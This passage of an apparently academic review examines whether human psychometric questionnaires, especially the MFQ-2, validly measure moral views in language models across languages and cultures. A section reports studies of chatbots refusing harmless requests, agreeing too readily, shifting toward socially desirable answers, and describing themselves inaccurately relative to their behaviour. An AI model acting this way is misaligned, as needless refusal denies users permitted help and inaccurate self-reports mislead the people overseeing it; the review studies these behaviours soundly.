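Repeated runs add little variation either. Across repeats with the same profiles, most of the models in the Lithuanian study were at least as consistent as people who take a questionnaire twice. Researchers can get more variation by sampling the answers, so that less probable ones sometimes appear, instead of always taking the most probable text. Libovický compared the two settings in a small Mistral model that reasoned before answering. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model's mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 without. The largest difference between any two countries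 in the comparison, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. The model was old, but any study can report both settings.

### What the corrections assume

**Reverse-worded items** can cancel agreement bias. If a person's true rating on a five-point scale is t and the bias adds a, the person answers t + a to an ordinary item and (6 − t) + a to its opposite. Reverse-scoring the second answer gives t − a, and the two average to t. This assumes that people understand the reversed item and agree equally readily with both versions, which is often untrue. Rudnev and colleagues had to drop all three reversed items from the moral vitalism scale. Models seem to follow the reversal, since all 31 that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked generally gave opposite answers to opposite items. But reversal doesn't remove social desirability bias. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4's shift toward socially desirable answers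 fell by only about half when every item was reversed. The MFQ-2 has no reversed items, so researchers would have to write some and collect new human data.

**Centring**, the first step of Haslett and colleagues' standardisation, subtracts each respondent's own average. In the example, it turns C's averages into +1.2 and −1.2, the same as A's, but leaves B's at +1.0 and −1.0. Their second step, dividing by each respondent's spread, would make B's averages match too and undo a model's compression. But centring hides real differences in overall moral concern, and dividing by spread hides differences in how strongly people distinguish between concerns. A country with milder views would look the same as one that merely avoids the extremes of the scale. Centring also distorts correlations, because each person's centred scores add up to zero. Six foundations with equal variances must then correlate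 at −0.2 on average, whatever people think.

**Forced choice** makes respondents choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada and colleagues built 30 such pairs and found that telling models to make a good impression had a significant effect in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait. Counting choices would produce scores with a fixed total, as centring does, so they estimated the traits with an item response model. The resulting scores matched the intended personas somewhat less closely than ratings did. The method assumes that both statements in a pair are equally desirable to everyone. If a loyalty statement and an equality statement sound equally good to Americans, one might still sound clearly better to Egyptians.

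Researchers can easily **balance option order** for models by showing the options in the original order in half of the runs and in reverse in the other half, as in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. This cancels the effect of position if it is equally strong in both directions. Huang's results show why yes-or-no questions require researchers to reverse the question as well.

**Anchoring vignettes** address differences in standards, including the reference-group effect. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people, such as a man who turns down a job abroad to stay near his parents. If a respondent in A and a respondent in B both rate their own loyalty 4, but the one in A rates the man 4 and the one in B rates him 5, the respondent in B ranks lower relative to him. King and colleagues tried this in 2004 with questions about political influence. Chinese respondents had rated their own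 say in government higher than Mexican respondents had, and adjusting the ratings with the vignettes reversed the order.

The method assumes that everyone sees the same amount of loyalty in the fictional man, and that each respondent applies the same standard to him as to themselves. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because developers train them in how to describe themselves, and that training may not affect how they rate the fictional man. If it raises only the self-ratings, the method will overstate the model's loyalty. Researchers could check for this by having the model rate a fictional character who behaves as it does.

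## Testing whether the instrument measures the same thing in a language model

Matching the conditions makes a model's scores fairer to compare with a human sample's, but it doesn't show that a loyalty item measures concern for loyalty in the model. Psychometricians would normally check this by treating the model as one more group and comparing its loadings and intercepts with those of people. Estimating loadings requires a group whose members differ from one another, and it isn't obvious what would count as a member when the respondent is a single model.

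### What to count as a respondent

Researchers can't validate an instrument on a single person. If a woman scores 4.2 on loyalty, her answers alone can't show that the six items measure loyalty. The evidence comes from the answers of hundreds of other people, among whom those who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) makes this point and adds that nobody knows whether a language model is more like an individual or a population. The model learned from text by countless people, so its answers might resemble draws from a population, but they might also resemble those of one average person.

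A formula shows what depends on this choice. Let y(mrp) be the answer of language model m to item p in run r. Then

y(mrp) = μ(p) + u(mp) + e(mrp)

Here μ(p) is the average answer of all models, u(mp) is the lasting difference between model m and that average, and e(mrp) is whatever changes from one run to the next. If models have a concern for loyalty, a model with more of it should have a higher u on all six loyalty items. A single model has only one value of u for each item, so we can't calculate correlations between items from its values of u. Running the questionnaire on it more times only adds values of e.

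Whether the values of e correlate depends on how researchers present the items. If each item gets its own conversation, run 7 of one item is independent of run 7 of another, so their true correlation is zero and any factor that emerges is due to chance. If all the items share a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so an early 5 may make later 5s more likely. The items then correlate, but the correlation may show only that the model is consistent within a conversation.

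| Respondents | What makes them differ | What a successful test would support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Random choices of words, and the effect of earlier answers in the same conversation | Very little about a lasting trait |
| One model with many personas | How the model portrays different people | Comparing the model's imitations of people with real people |
| Many models | Differences in size, training data and later fine-tuning | Comparing models with one another and, if the loadings and intercepts match those of people, with people |

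A set of many models is the closest equivalent of a human sample, but these sets are small. With 25 models, two unrelated items can easily show a correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4 by chance. Based on earlier simulations, the recommended minimum for the alignment method is 250 people per group. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public leaderboard lists more than 4,500 models. However, many of these are variants of the same few originals, so they are not independent.

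### Repeated runs of one model

The early tests used personality questionnaires and models that are now old. Dorner and colleagues (2023) gave several models a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites the study among those that found that models tended to agree with statements of all kinds and that the items did not group into the expected five traits.

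Peereboom and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire has 60 items on six personality traits, and the other has 42 items on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each run used a single prompt containing all the items, and each model produced between 387 and 401 valid runs.

Peereboom and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 Turbo out of the factor analysis because it gave the same answer to some items in every run. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers to the items on dark traits had too little in common to analyse. On the personality items, the six-factor model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. The researchers therefore couldn't run an invariance test.

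The human answers didn't fit the six-factor model well either, with a CFI of .75. But when the researchers let the data determine the factors, most items in the human data grouped roughly as the theory predicts. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, probably because runs differed in how readily the model agreed with statements. The researchers had also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, so they repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures. They still found no sensible structure.

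Average scores would have hidden much of this. Among the people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, from −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher who looked only at scale scores might have taken them as evidence that the questionnaires work in GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.4, meaning that runs with higher scores for honesty and humility also tended to have higher scores for the dark traits.

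The missing factors may mean that these models had no such traits, or that repeated runs of one model are not a suitable way to detect them. Peereboom and colleagues reply that honesty and the dark traits should still correlate negatively even if a model is like one individual. This doesn't follow, because correlations within a person can differ from correlations between people. Fast typists often make fewer errors than slow ones, but the same typist usually makes more errors when hurrying. The study is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting these models' average scores than against the models having the traits.

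### One model with many personas

Giving a model personas makes its answers vary more, and some tests that used personas have succeeded. For *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to impersonate about 300 British people who varied in age, gender and, in three of the four studies, ethnicity. They averaged the answers to each item across three wordings of the prompt, then tested invariance between the simulated sample and a real British sample of about the same size.

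Cipriani and colleagues used four scales, none of which measures moral views. Two were existing scales that researchers had developed from human answers. For the other two, the team chose the items and factors from GPT-4o-mini's answers and surveyed people only afterwards.

| Scale | Developed on | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | People | .894 | .853 | .762 | Failed at the configural step |
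| Confidence with digital technology | People | .953 | .937 | .906 | Configural, and metric in part |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | Simulated answers | .980 | .972 | .961 | Scalar |
| Anxiety about AI | Simulated answers | .962 | .956 | .949 | Scalar |

The paper's summary is too generous in calling configural and metric invariance consistent, since the climate scale reached neither. The scale on shame and guilt passed the scalar step even though its CFI fell by .011, just over the researchers' limit of .010. Still, both new scales come close to full comparability of means, which is a real success for a small model from 2024.

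Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the new scales did better because a language model interprets items in a more standard way than people do, so scales built on its answers generalise well. A simpler explanation is that they kept the items that formed clear factors in GPT-4o-mini's answers, so the new scales already suited the model and only had to work in people as well. Psychologists developed the usual moral questionnaires on human answers, as they did the climate and technology scales, so the weaker results for those two scales are probably the better guide to what would happen with the MFQ-2.

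None of the four scales had equal error variances in the two samples. The averaging may be part of the reason, since the mean of three independent answers has a third of the random variance of one answer. The climate scale also worked differently for male and female personas. When the researchers required equal intercepts for the two, the CFI fell from about .82 to .64, so changing one word in the persona evidently moved some items more than others.

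Even on the two new scales, the personas' scores differed significantly from people's on shame, guilt and four of the five kinds of anxiety about AI.

The technology study matched each persona to a real person of the same age and gender, but their scores on the same subscale correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34. The simulated scores for confidence in communicating online correlated slightly better with people's confidence in solving problems (0.35) than with their confidence in communicating (0.30). The personas seem to have captured a general effect of age and gender rather than each person's pattern of strengths. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a category error to treat random variation in one model's output as differences between individuals.

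Studies with other kinds of persona have had mixed results. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, gave five models a 44-item questionnaire on motivation and learning strategies and found that Gemini 2 Flash came closest to the expected structure. They also review earlier work, including a study by Petrov and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave somewhat human-like answers with generic personas but poor ones with specific demographic profiles.

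Some personas contain the trait that the researcher hopes to find. If a prompt describes someone as talkative and energetic, a competent model will rate that person high on every extraversion item. A hundred such prompts, some for extraverts and some for introverts, will produce a clear extraversion factor, which shows that the model can match statements to adjectives. Describing some personas as patriotic and devoted to their families would produce a loyalty factor just as easily, but that factor would provide no evidence about the model's own concern for loyalty.

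### When the structure is too neat

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided that problem, because the employee profiles they gave to 37 models contained only background details such as age, job and employer's size. They meant to test invariance as well, but dropped the test because the factor models didn't converge reliably. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead compared the loadings in the simulated answers of 100 employees with those in the human data, using a measure called Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings λ in one group and κ in the other, it is

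φ = Σ λ(p)κ(p) / √(Σ λ(p)² × Σ κ(p)²)

A φ of 1 means the loadings are proportional. But φ is also high whenever most loadings are positive and of similar size. Suppose five items have loadings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in people, and the same values in reverse order in a language model. Then φ is 0.89, even though the item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in the model.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ after each shuffle to find out how much agreement would arise by chance.

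| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |

The engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, but the work performance result is much more convincing because shuffled loadings agreed so poorly there. The seven models that failed on work performance had no usable factor solution.

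Models also tended to blur distinctions that people make. A standard check compares how strongly items correlate across two subscales with how strongly they correlate within each. If the ratio is above 0.85, the subscales are hard to tell apart. This was true of 4 of the 12 pairs (33 percent) in the human data and 67 percent in the average model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest, without having tested it, that a model may turn a persona into a single theme, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every item that sounds similar.

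If models did the same on a moral questionnaire, a persona that came across as virtuous would score high on care, loyalty and purity all at once, even where people who care about one are often indifferent to another. Each scale would look very reliable because its items would correlate strongly, and the mistake would show only in the correlations between scales.

In the same audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on the simulated employees and used it to predict the answers of real ones. This model did worse than guessing the average for everybody, with an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a model trained on real people. Given one simulated and one real respondent, a simple classifier typically picked out the simulated one 99 percent of the time.

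They also built a statistical generator, a Gaussian copula, which reproduces how often people choose each option and how the items correlate. It contains no language model and no traits. The classifier couldn't distinguish its output from real people's answers. On a combined score of similarity to the human data, a copula fitted to other employees' answers reached 0.82 out of 1, and the best language model reached 0.81.

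### Many models as the sample

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, and treated each model as one respondent. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, then looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models.

One combination accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance, and the next for 12.0 percent. The first had a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores. These covered subjects as different as empathy, anxiety and a need for certainty, so one broad difference between models accounted for much of what looked like separate traits.

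Three psychology students rated 300 of the items, without seeing any model's answers, to help identify this difference. Models at one end of the dimension were more inclined to agree with items about inner experience and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. This explanation is partial, because six rated properties together explained only 22 percent of the differences in how strongly items were related to the dimension. A model's developer doesn't determine its position, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34 on a range with an upper end of about 8.

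A model's tendency to claim experiences could easily distort its moral scores. If a care item mentions feeling pain at another person's suffering, a model trained not to claim feelings may give it a low rating, while a model that readily answers as a person would may give it a high one. This difference may be unrelated to how the models treat people who are suffering.

One of the 45 questionnaires is a moral instrument, the original MFQ. Only 34 of the 50 models gave a usable answer to every item. Plisiecki and colleagues retained two factors, whereas moral foundations theory predicts five. The two might correspond to the division in the Norwegian sample described earlier, where care and fairness went together and the other three foundations formed a second cluster, but we can't tell from the number of factors alone. The analysis used 32 items, presumably the 30 scored ones and two attention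 checks, so there were barely more models than items. A sample that small could miss weaker factors.

This exploratory analysis had no human group, so it doesn't test invariance. Factors are also easy to find. The study included an eight-item scale that its creators described as a "measure of nothing", and the answers to it also yielded two factors. The first explained 28 percent of the variance, compared with 24 percent for the first factor of the MFQ. Short scales tend to get higher figures by chance, so this comparison doesn't show that the MFQ is meaningless in models, but it does show why a factor needs support from evidence outside the questionnaire.

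### A questionnaire written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* examines whether human questionnaires fail in models because they ask about human traits. Its author, Contreras, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models.

The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When Contreras split the runs into two halves, the factors matched almost perfectly (φ ≥ .957). But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match shows that these models are consistent, not that other models would produce the same factors. In a harder test, which left out one developer at a time, most factors replicated, but φ for verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. The factor model also fitted the full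 set of answers poorly, with a CFI of .646 at best.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests that invited these behaviours, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. If a model that describes itself as guarded is also cautious in practice, the two sets of scores should correlate.

| Factor | Correlation between self-description and people's ratings |
|---|---|
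| Verbosity | .40 |
| Responsiveness | .18 |
| Boldness | .10 |
| Deference | −.10 |
| Guardedness | −.14 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the raters' judgments was .09, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low average, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. The result for guardedness is especially informative because raters agreed most about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but raters found it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are imprecise, and verbosity may be a real exception.

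The gap also appeared within the questionnaire. On some items, models rated statements, and on others they chose what they would do in a short scenario. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. If moral instruments behave similarly, a model that endorses impartial beneficence on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale may not make utilitarian choices in dilemmas.

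Researchers who can't afford human raters often ask other language models to judge. For responsiveness, scores on Contreras's instrument correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings and only .18 with human ratings, although the two sets of ratings largely agreed with each other. Researchers using only the model judges would have concluded that self-description works as a measure of responsiveness. The difference between the correlations was significant in a single test (p = .04) and needs replication.

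### Shifts between translated versions

Most comparisons with several countries use several languages, so a questionnaire that works in English also has to work in the other languages. The shifts of 5 to 20 percent between translations mentioned earlier come from a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues, who tested standard psychological scales on models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested newer models and found an average shift of 0.26 points between Lithuanian and English.

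In that test, the models received the same 30 employee profiles in both languages. Answers to the same item correlated at 0.89 between languages, so an item rated high in one was usually rated high in the other. But the shift in ratings varied widely by model. It was 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.80 for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

If all six items of a scale moved by 0.26 points in the same direction, the scale score would also move by 0.26 points. If they moved independently in random directions, the score would typically move by about 0.26 / √6, or 0.1 points. Either shift could change which country is nearest to the model when several are almost equally close.

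The persona and the answer labels changed language along with the items. The study also had no English-speaking employees, so it can't show whether people's answers shift by the same amount.

Differences between two language versions of a survey are in one respect easier to study in models than in people, because a model can answer both versions in separate conversations with no memory of the other. A bilingual person who answers both may remember the first, so researchers usually give each version to different people. If many models rate one loyalty item lower in Arabic than in English, while the other loyalty items get similar ratings in both, that item is probably biased between the two versions for models, though testing whether it is also biased for people requires human respondents.

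### Whether to give human tests to models at all

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI systems. They compare the practice with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

There are two main reasons to doubt that a moral survey measures the same thing in a language model as in people. First, the survey's scoring depends on loadings that researchers estimated in a particular human population, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. Second, the trait itself may not exist outside human life. Purity is a plausible example, because moral psychologists link it to disgust, food, sex and disease, and a model has no body to protect.

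Sühr and colleagues add that comparing average scores is too easy a test, because a model can resemble people for trivial reasons. On one Big Five questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. If half of the items are reverse-scored, a model that ignores their content and answers 4 to everything would average (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which is within the human range. On the MFQ-2, which has no reversed items, the same model would score 4 on every foundation, within 0.2 points of Egypt's average on purity.

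The alternative is to treat the answers only as behaviour. Peereboom and colleagues describe a field called machine behaviour, which studies AI systems by observing what they do, much as biologists study animals. A researcher can then record that a model rated a loyalty item 4 and that people in Peru gave it a certain average rating, without assuming that a trait of loyalty produced the model's answer. These records are useful because people ask chatbots what they think about abortion or loyalty to one's country, and the answers may influence them.

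This reply is sound as long as researchers claim only that the answers are similar. Sühr and colleagues could accept such claims too, since they object to reading such scores as human traits but allow that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative.

The behavioural reading becomes weaker once researchers add up the answers. Averaging six ratings and calling the result "loyalty" assumes that the six measure the same thing, which nobody has established in models. Researchers also cannot assume that the model will behave similarly elsewhere. In Contreras's study, three kinds of behaviour (rating statements, choosing between scenarios and replying to ordinary requests) hardly predicted one another.

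A researcher who claims that a model cares about loyalty as much as Peruvians do would have to answer the objections of Sühr and colleagues, who regard measurement invariance as necessary for such a claim. Invariance isn't sufficient, because a program that uses a Gaussian copula to copy the correlations in human answers could pass an invariance test without caring about anything. Language models learn from text that includes many human opinions and descriptions of people, so they could also reproduce some of those correlations.

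Sühr and colleagues recommend writing new tests for AI systems, but these can also fail to predict behaviour. Contreras wrote such a questionnaire, and its factors were consistent but its scores barely predicted what models did. Researchers therefore need to check scores against models' behaviour, whether a test was written for humans or for AI systems. Sühr and colleagues report that Jung and colleagues (2026) did this for human scales measuring sexism, racism and morality. Jung and colleagues ranked models by their scores on each scale and by their performance on related tasks, and the rankings didn't agree well enough to support using the scales on models.

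## What published comparisons of models with human populations can support

Researchers who compare language models with human populations usually rely on tests of the questionnaire in people. Aksoy presents measurement invariance as one of the MFQ-2's main improvements, and *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* calls the questionnaire extensively validated, but neither study checks whether the items work the same way in its models. Some of their findings still hold because they require weaker assumptions. Several newer studies use designs that rule out particular errors.

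### Which moral foundations support a comparison

Aksoy compared her four models with people from the MFQ-2 study by Atari and colleagues. She drew 100 people at random for each of six languages, and left out Chinese and Farsi because there was too little data. For each model and foundation, she tested whether the model's average differed from the human average, apparently with all six languages pooled. The difference was significant in 19 of the 24 tests.

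| Foundation | Comparable across the 19 nations? | Models that differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Yes | All but Llama 3.1 |
| Proportionality | Yes | All but GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Authority | Yes | All but GPT-4o-mini |
| Equality | Only by the looser limit | All four |
| Loyalty | Only by the looser limit | Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo |
| Purity | No | All four |

Nine of the 19 differences are on care, proportionality and authority, where the human scores are most comparable. Six are on equality and loyalty, and four are on purity. The purity results are weakest because the human average mixes scores that don't mean the same thing in every country.

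The purity items may also measure something different in models. One is the claim that people should use natural medicines rather than chemically identical human-made ones. A model may reject this as poor medical advice, which has little to do with purity.

Pooling the languages also hides errors that cancel out, so a model can match people on average while getting the differences between populations wrong. GPT-4o-mini's overall authority score did not differ significantly from people's. But its score was higher in Japanese (4.04) than in any of the other seven languages, whereas Japan had the lowest human average of the 19 nations. Aksoy's results for separate languages do show large deviations in Japanese.

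The order of a model's own scores is safer to interpret. GPT-4o-mini rated care highest and equality lowest in all eight languages, although care was only 0.01 points ahead of proportionality in Farsi. A bias that raises or lowers every answer in a language can't produce this order. The label "equality" is misleading, though, because all six equality items are about sharing money, resources or rewards. The low scores show weak support for equal incomes, but we can infer little from them about whether the model favours treating people equally.

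*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* used the same questionnaire to test whether models can answer as members of different cultures. It gave six open models short prompts that each named one of 19 cultures, and collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and culture. It concludes that models understate moral differences between cultures. Among people, it finds the largest differences on authority, loyalty and purity, but of these three, only authority clearly passed the test of comparability.

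Bias in the human scores can make this flattening look worse than it is. Suppose the true national averages for purity have a standard deviation of 0.4, and measurement biases unrelated to those averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. The observed averages then have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. A model that reproduced the true averages perfectly would seem to have shrunk the differences between countries by a fifth.

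The reported distances between models and people are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B, answering as a Japanese person, has a mean absolute difference of 4.335 from the Japanese sample, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. The paper also lists "liberty" as one of the six foundations and doesn't list equality and proportionality separately, so its labels may not match the questionnaire's scales.

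The same study has better evidence, which doesn't depend on human scores. For each of the 36 items, it tested whether a model's answers differed between the cultural personas. They differed significantly on 34 items with Qwen 2.5 7B and 21 with Llama 3.1 8B, but on only two with Mistral 7B, about as many as chance would produce. Naming a culture therefore affects some models' answers much more than others'. These tests don't show whether the answers change in the right direction.

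*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that GPT models underestimated purity in their guesses about 48 countries. If the survey overstates purity in some countries and understates it in others, these errors partly cancel in the average. The finding that the models generally underestimate purity is therefore more reliable than the measured error for any one country.

The geographic pattern calls for more caution. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same research, reports that the models were more accurate about Western societies and especially inaccurate about the Middle East. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers suspected that the models were stereotyping by attributing more moral concern to Western societies than to others.

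A much simpler error, guessing the same score for every country, could produce part of this pattern. A model that guessed 3 for purity everywhere would be wrong by 0.49 for Ireland and by 1.19 for Egypt. To show stereotyping, researchers need to find that the model's estimates differ between countries in the wrong way, not just that its errors are larger for distant countries. For purity, they also need to show that the gap between the countries in the survey is real.

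### When a language stands in for a country

Aksoy also compared languages she classed as WEIRD (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with languages she classed as non-WEIRD (Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese). But many speakers of the first four don't live in Western countries. The 19-nation data include Spanish speakers from Colombia, Mexico and Peru. The English answers probably came from countries such as Nigeria, South Africa and Ireland, since the United States wasn't one of the 19 nations.

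The grouping doesn't describe the models' answers well either. GPT-4o-mini's care scores differed by 0.37 points between the two groups, but within the WEIRD group they ranged from 4.90 in English to 4.18 in Spanish, a gap almost twice as large. Its highest care score was in Japanese, which is in the non-WEIRD group.

One of the group results also appears to be a mistake. Aksoy writes that all four models scored higher on purity in the WEIRD languages. But her averages for each language give GPT-4o-mini a mean of 3.21 in the WEIRD languages and 3.47 in the others. The table of group averages has these two numbers reversed. They were probably swapped there, because the test statistic is negative, as it is for the model's other scores that were higher in the non-WEIRD languages.

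Some differences look more like effects of the answer scale than of moral views. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 3.95 over the six foundations in French but 2.77 in Spanish, and it scored lower in Spanish on every foundation. It more likely used the answer options differently in the two languages than learned much less concern for all six foundations from Spanish text. The machine-translated instructions listed those options, and even a correct Spanish label can be stronger or weaker than the French one.

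With only one Spanish version, nobody can tell whether the shift comes from Spanish or from that wording. A second translation of the same instructions would help separate the two. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores rose by a point with new labels, the original result would reflect the labels. The official translation of the items has the same limitation, because competent translators could have worded them differently.

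The problem of matching languages to populations is greater in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which introduced MultiTP, in 107 languages. The paper compares a model's preferences on six features of the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas, including the characters' species, age and number, with human preferences from about 40 million decisions on the original Moral Machine website.

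The website was available in only ten languages, so nobody answered the human version in most of the languages used to prompt the models. Researchers therefore have to infer a language group's preferences from responses in the countries where its speakers live. A model prompted in Yoruba, for example, would be compared mainly with visitors from Nigeria, many of whom speak other languages and probably used the English site.

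When a language is spoken in several countries, a model can also match the average for the language without matching any of those countries. Suppose that 60 percent of the speakers live in a country where the preference for sparing the young is 0.5, and 40 percent live in one where it is 0.2. A model with a preference of 0.38 would match the weighted average but neither country.

These errors in the human data make any agreement look weaker than it is. Poor agreement between models and people is therefore weak evidence that the models misrepresent the speakers of a language. Changes in a model's choices between languages are more reliable evidence, because they don't depend on the human data. Aksoy reports that a separate 2024 study by Vida and colleagues, which gave models Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, also found inconsistencies between languages. Neither study can show from those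 changes alone that a model has adopted the preferences of the people who speak each language.

### Whether models resemble Western populations

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared GPT models with people around the world, partly using questions from the World Values Survey. They found that the models' answers were an outlier among human populations and that the models most resembled people from WEIRD societies. The resemblance was weaker for populations less like those societies, with a correlation of −0.70.

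These two findings are compatible, because a model can be closer to Americans than to any other population without being much like them. If national averages on a question run from 3 to 4 and a model scores 4.6, the model is closest to the country at 4, but further from it than most countries are from one another.

The correlation is also stronger evidence than a single nearest country would be. A bias of a few hundredths of a point can change which country is nearest, but it can hardly create a trend across dozens of countries. Biases unrelated to a country's distance from the West would weaken the trend. A bias could create it only by growing with that distance. This could happen if translated questions work less well in more distant cultures, or if people there use the answer scale in a way that models don't.

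Later studies have repeated the comparison with other models. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen. They measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries and checked them against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. The second check doesn't require comparable survey scores, because it compares the answers with a text. But it shows whether an answer is acceptable under that text, not whose views the answer resembles.

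Haslett and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American models rules out more alternative explanations. The Chinese models also leaned towards American answers, even when prompted in Chinese, so neither American companies' choices nor English prompts can fully explain the result. Item bias between the Chinese and American human samples could still account for some of the gap.

Together, these studies make a general lean towards Western survey answers one of the better-supported findings about models. The studies support the direction of the lean, but its size depends on the questions and the human samples.

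### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When someone describes a problem to a chatbot in Chinese, the model usually reasons in Chinese too. If its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, the language of the story or the language of the reasoning could be responsible. Li and colleagues separated the two by giving nine models each story in English and in Chinese, and instructing them to reason in English or in Chinese. Two of the four resulting conditions mix the languages.

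In one of their stories, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read and reasoned in English but sided with them when it read and reasoned in Chinese.

To measure the two effects, let Y(s, r) be the percentage of stories in which a model condemns the narrator, with s for the language of the story and r for the language of the reasoning. Writing E for English and C for Chinese,

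story effect = ½ × (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)

reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|)

| Stories | Average story effect | Average reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Chinese benchmark | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |

On both sets of stories, changing the language of the reasoning moved the overall rate of condemnation about twice as much as changing the language of the story. The effects varied greatly between models. The rate for Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, moved by more than 20 points when its reasoning language changed, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than 3 points for either change.

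The factor of two applies only to the overall rate. Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts changed. On the Reddit posts, changing the post's language and changing the reasoning language reversed roughly equal numbers of verdicts. On the Chinese stories, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts than changing the reasoning language in seven of the nine models.

The two results are compatible if changing the story's language shifts verdicts in both directions. If ten stories in a hundred go from condemnation to approval and ten go the other way, 20 verdicts have changed but the overall rate of condemnation is the same. If the split is 14 to 6, the same number of verdicts change but the rate moves by 8 percentage points. Reasoning in Chinese seems to shift verdicts more consistently towards leniency. For a user asking about one particular problem, the language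 of the story can matter just as much as the language of reasoning.

Each model judged the same stories in every condition, so differences in subject matter can't explain the shift. The Chinese wording of the stories can't explain the whole shift, because a model's verdicts changed even when only its reasoning language changed. With Google Translate, changing the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of changing the story language.

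The cause of the reasoning effect is less clear. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, so the instruction assigned an identity as well as a language. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Some models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. Among the models that mostly did, the reasoning effect on the Chinese stories was 1.6 times the story effect.

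Li and colleagues also report that models are more lenient than people. The models condemned the narrator in 39.6 percent of the Reddit posts on average, compared with 53.6 percent for the Reddit community. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 29.7 and 50 percent. But people who comment on a forum about bad behaviour may enjoy condemning it, and the Chinese labels came from a multiple-choice test. It is safe to conclude only that the models were more lenient than those two sources.

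Nobody gave the same stories to Chinese and American readers, so the study can't show whether the models' greater leniency in Chinese matches a human difference. The language effects don't depend on human data, because they come from comparing each model's own answers across languages.

### Checking against judgments from each language

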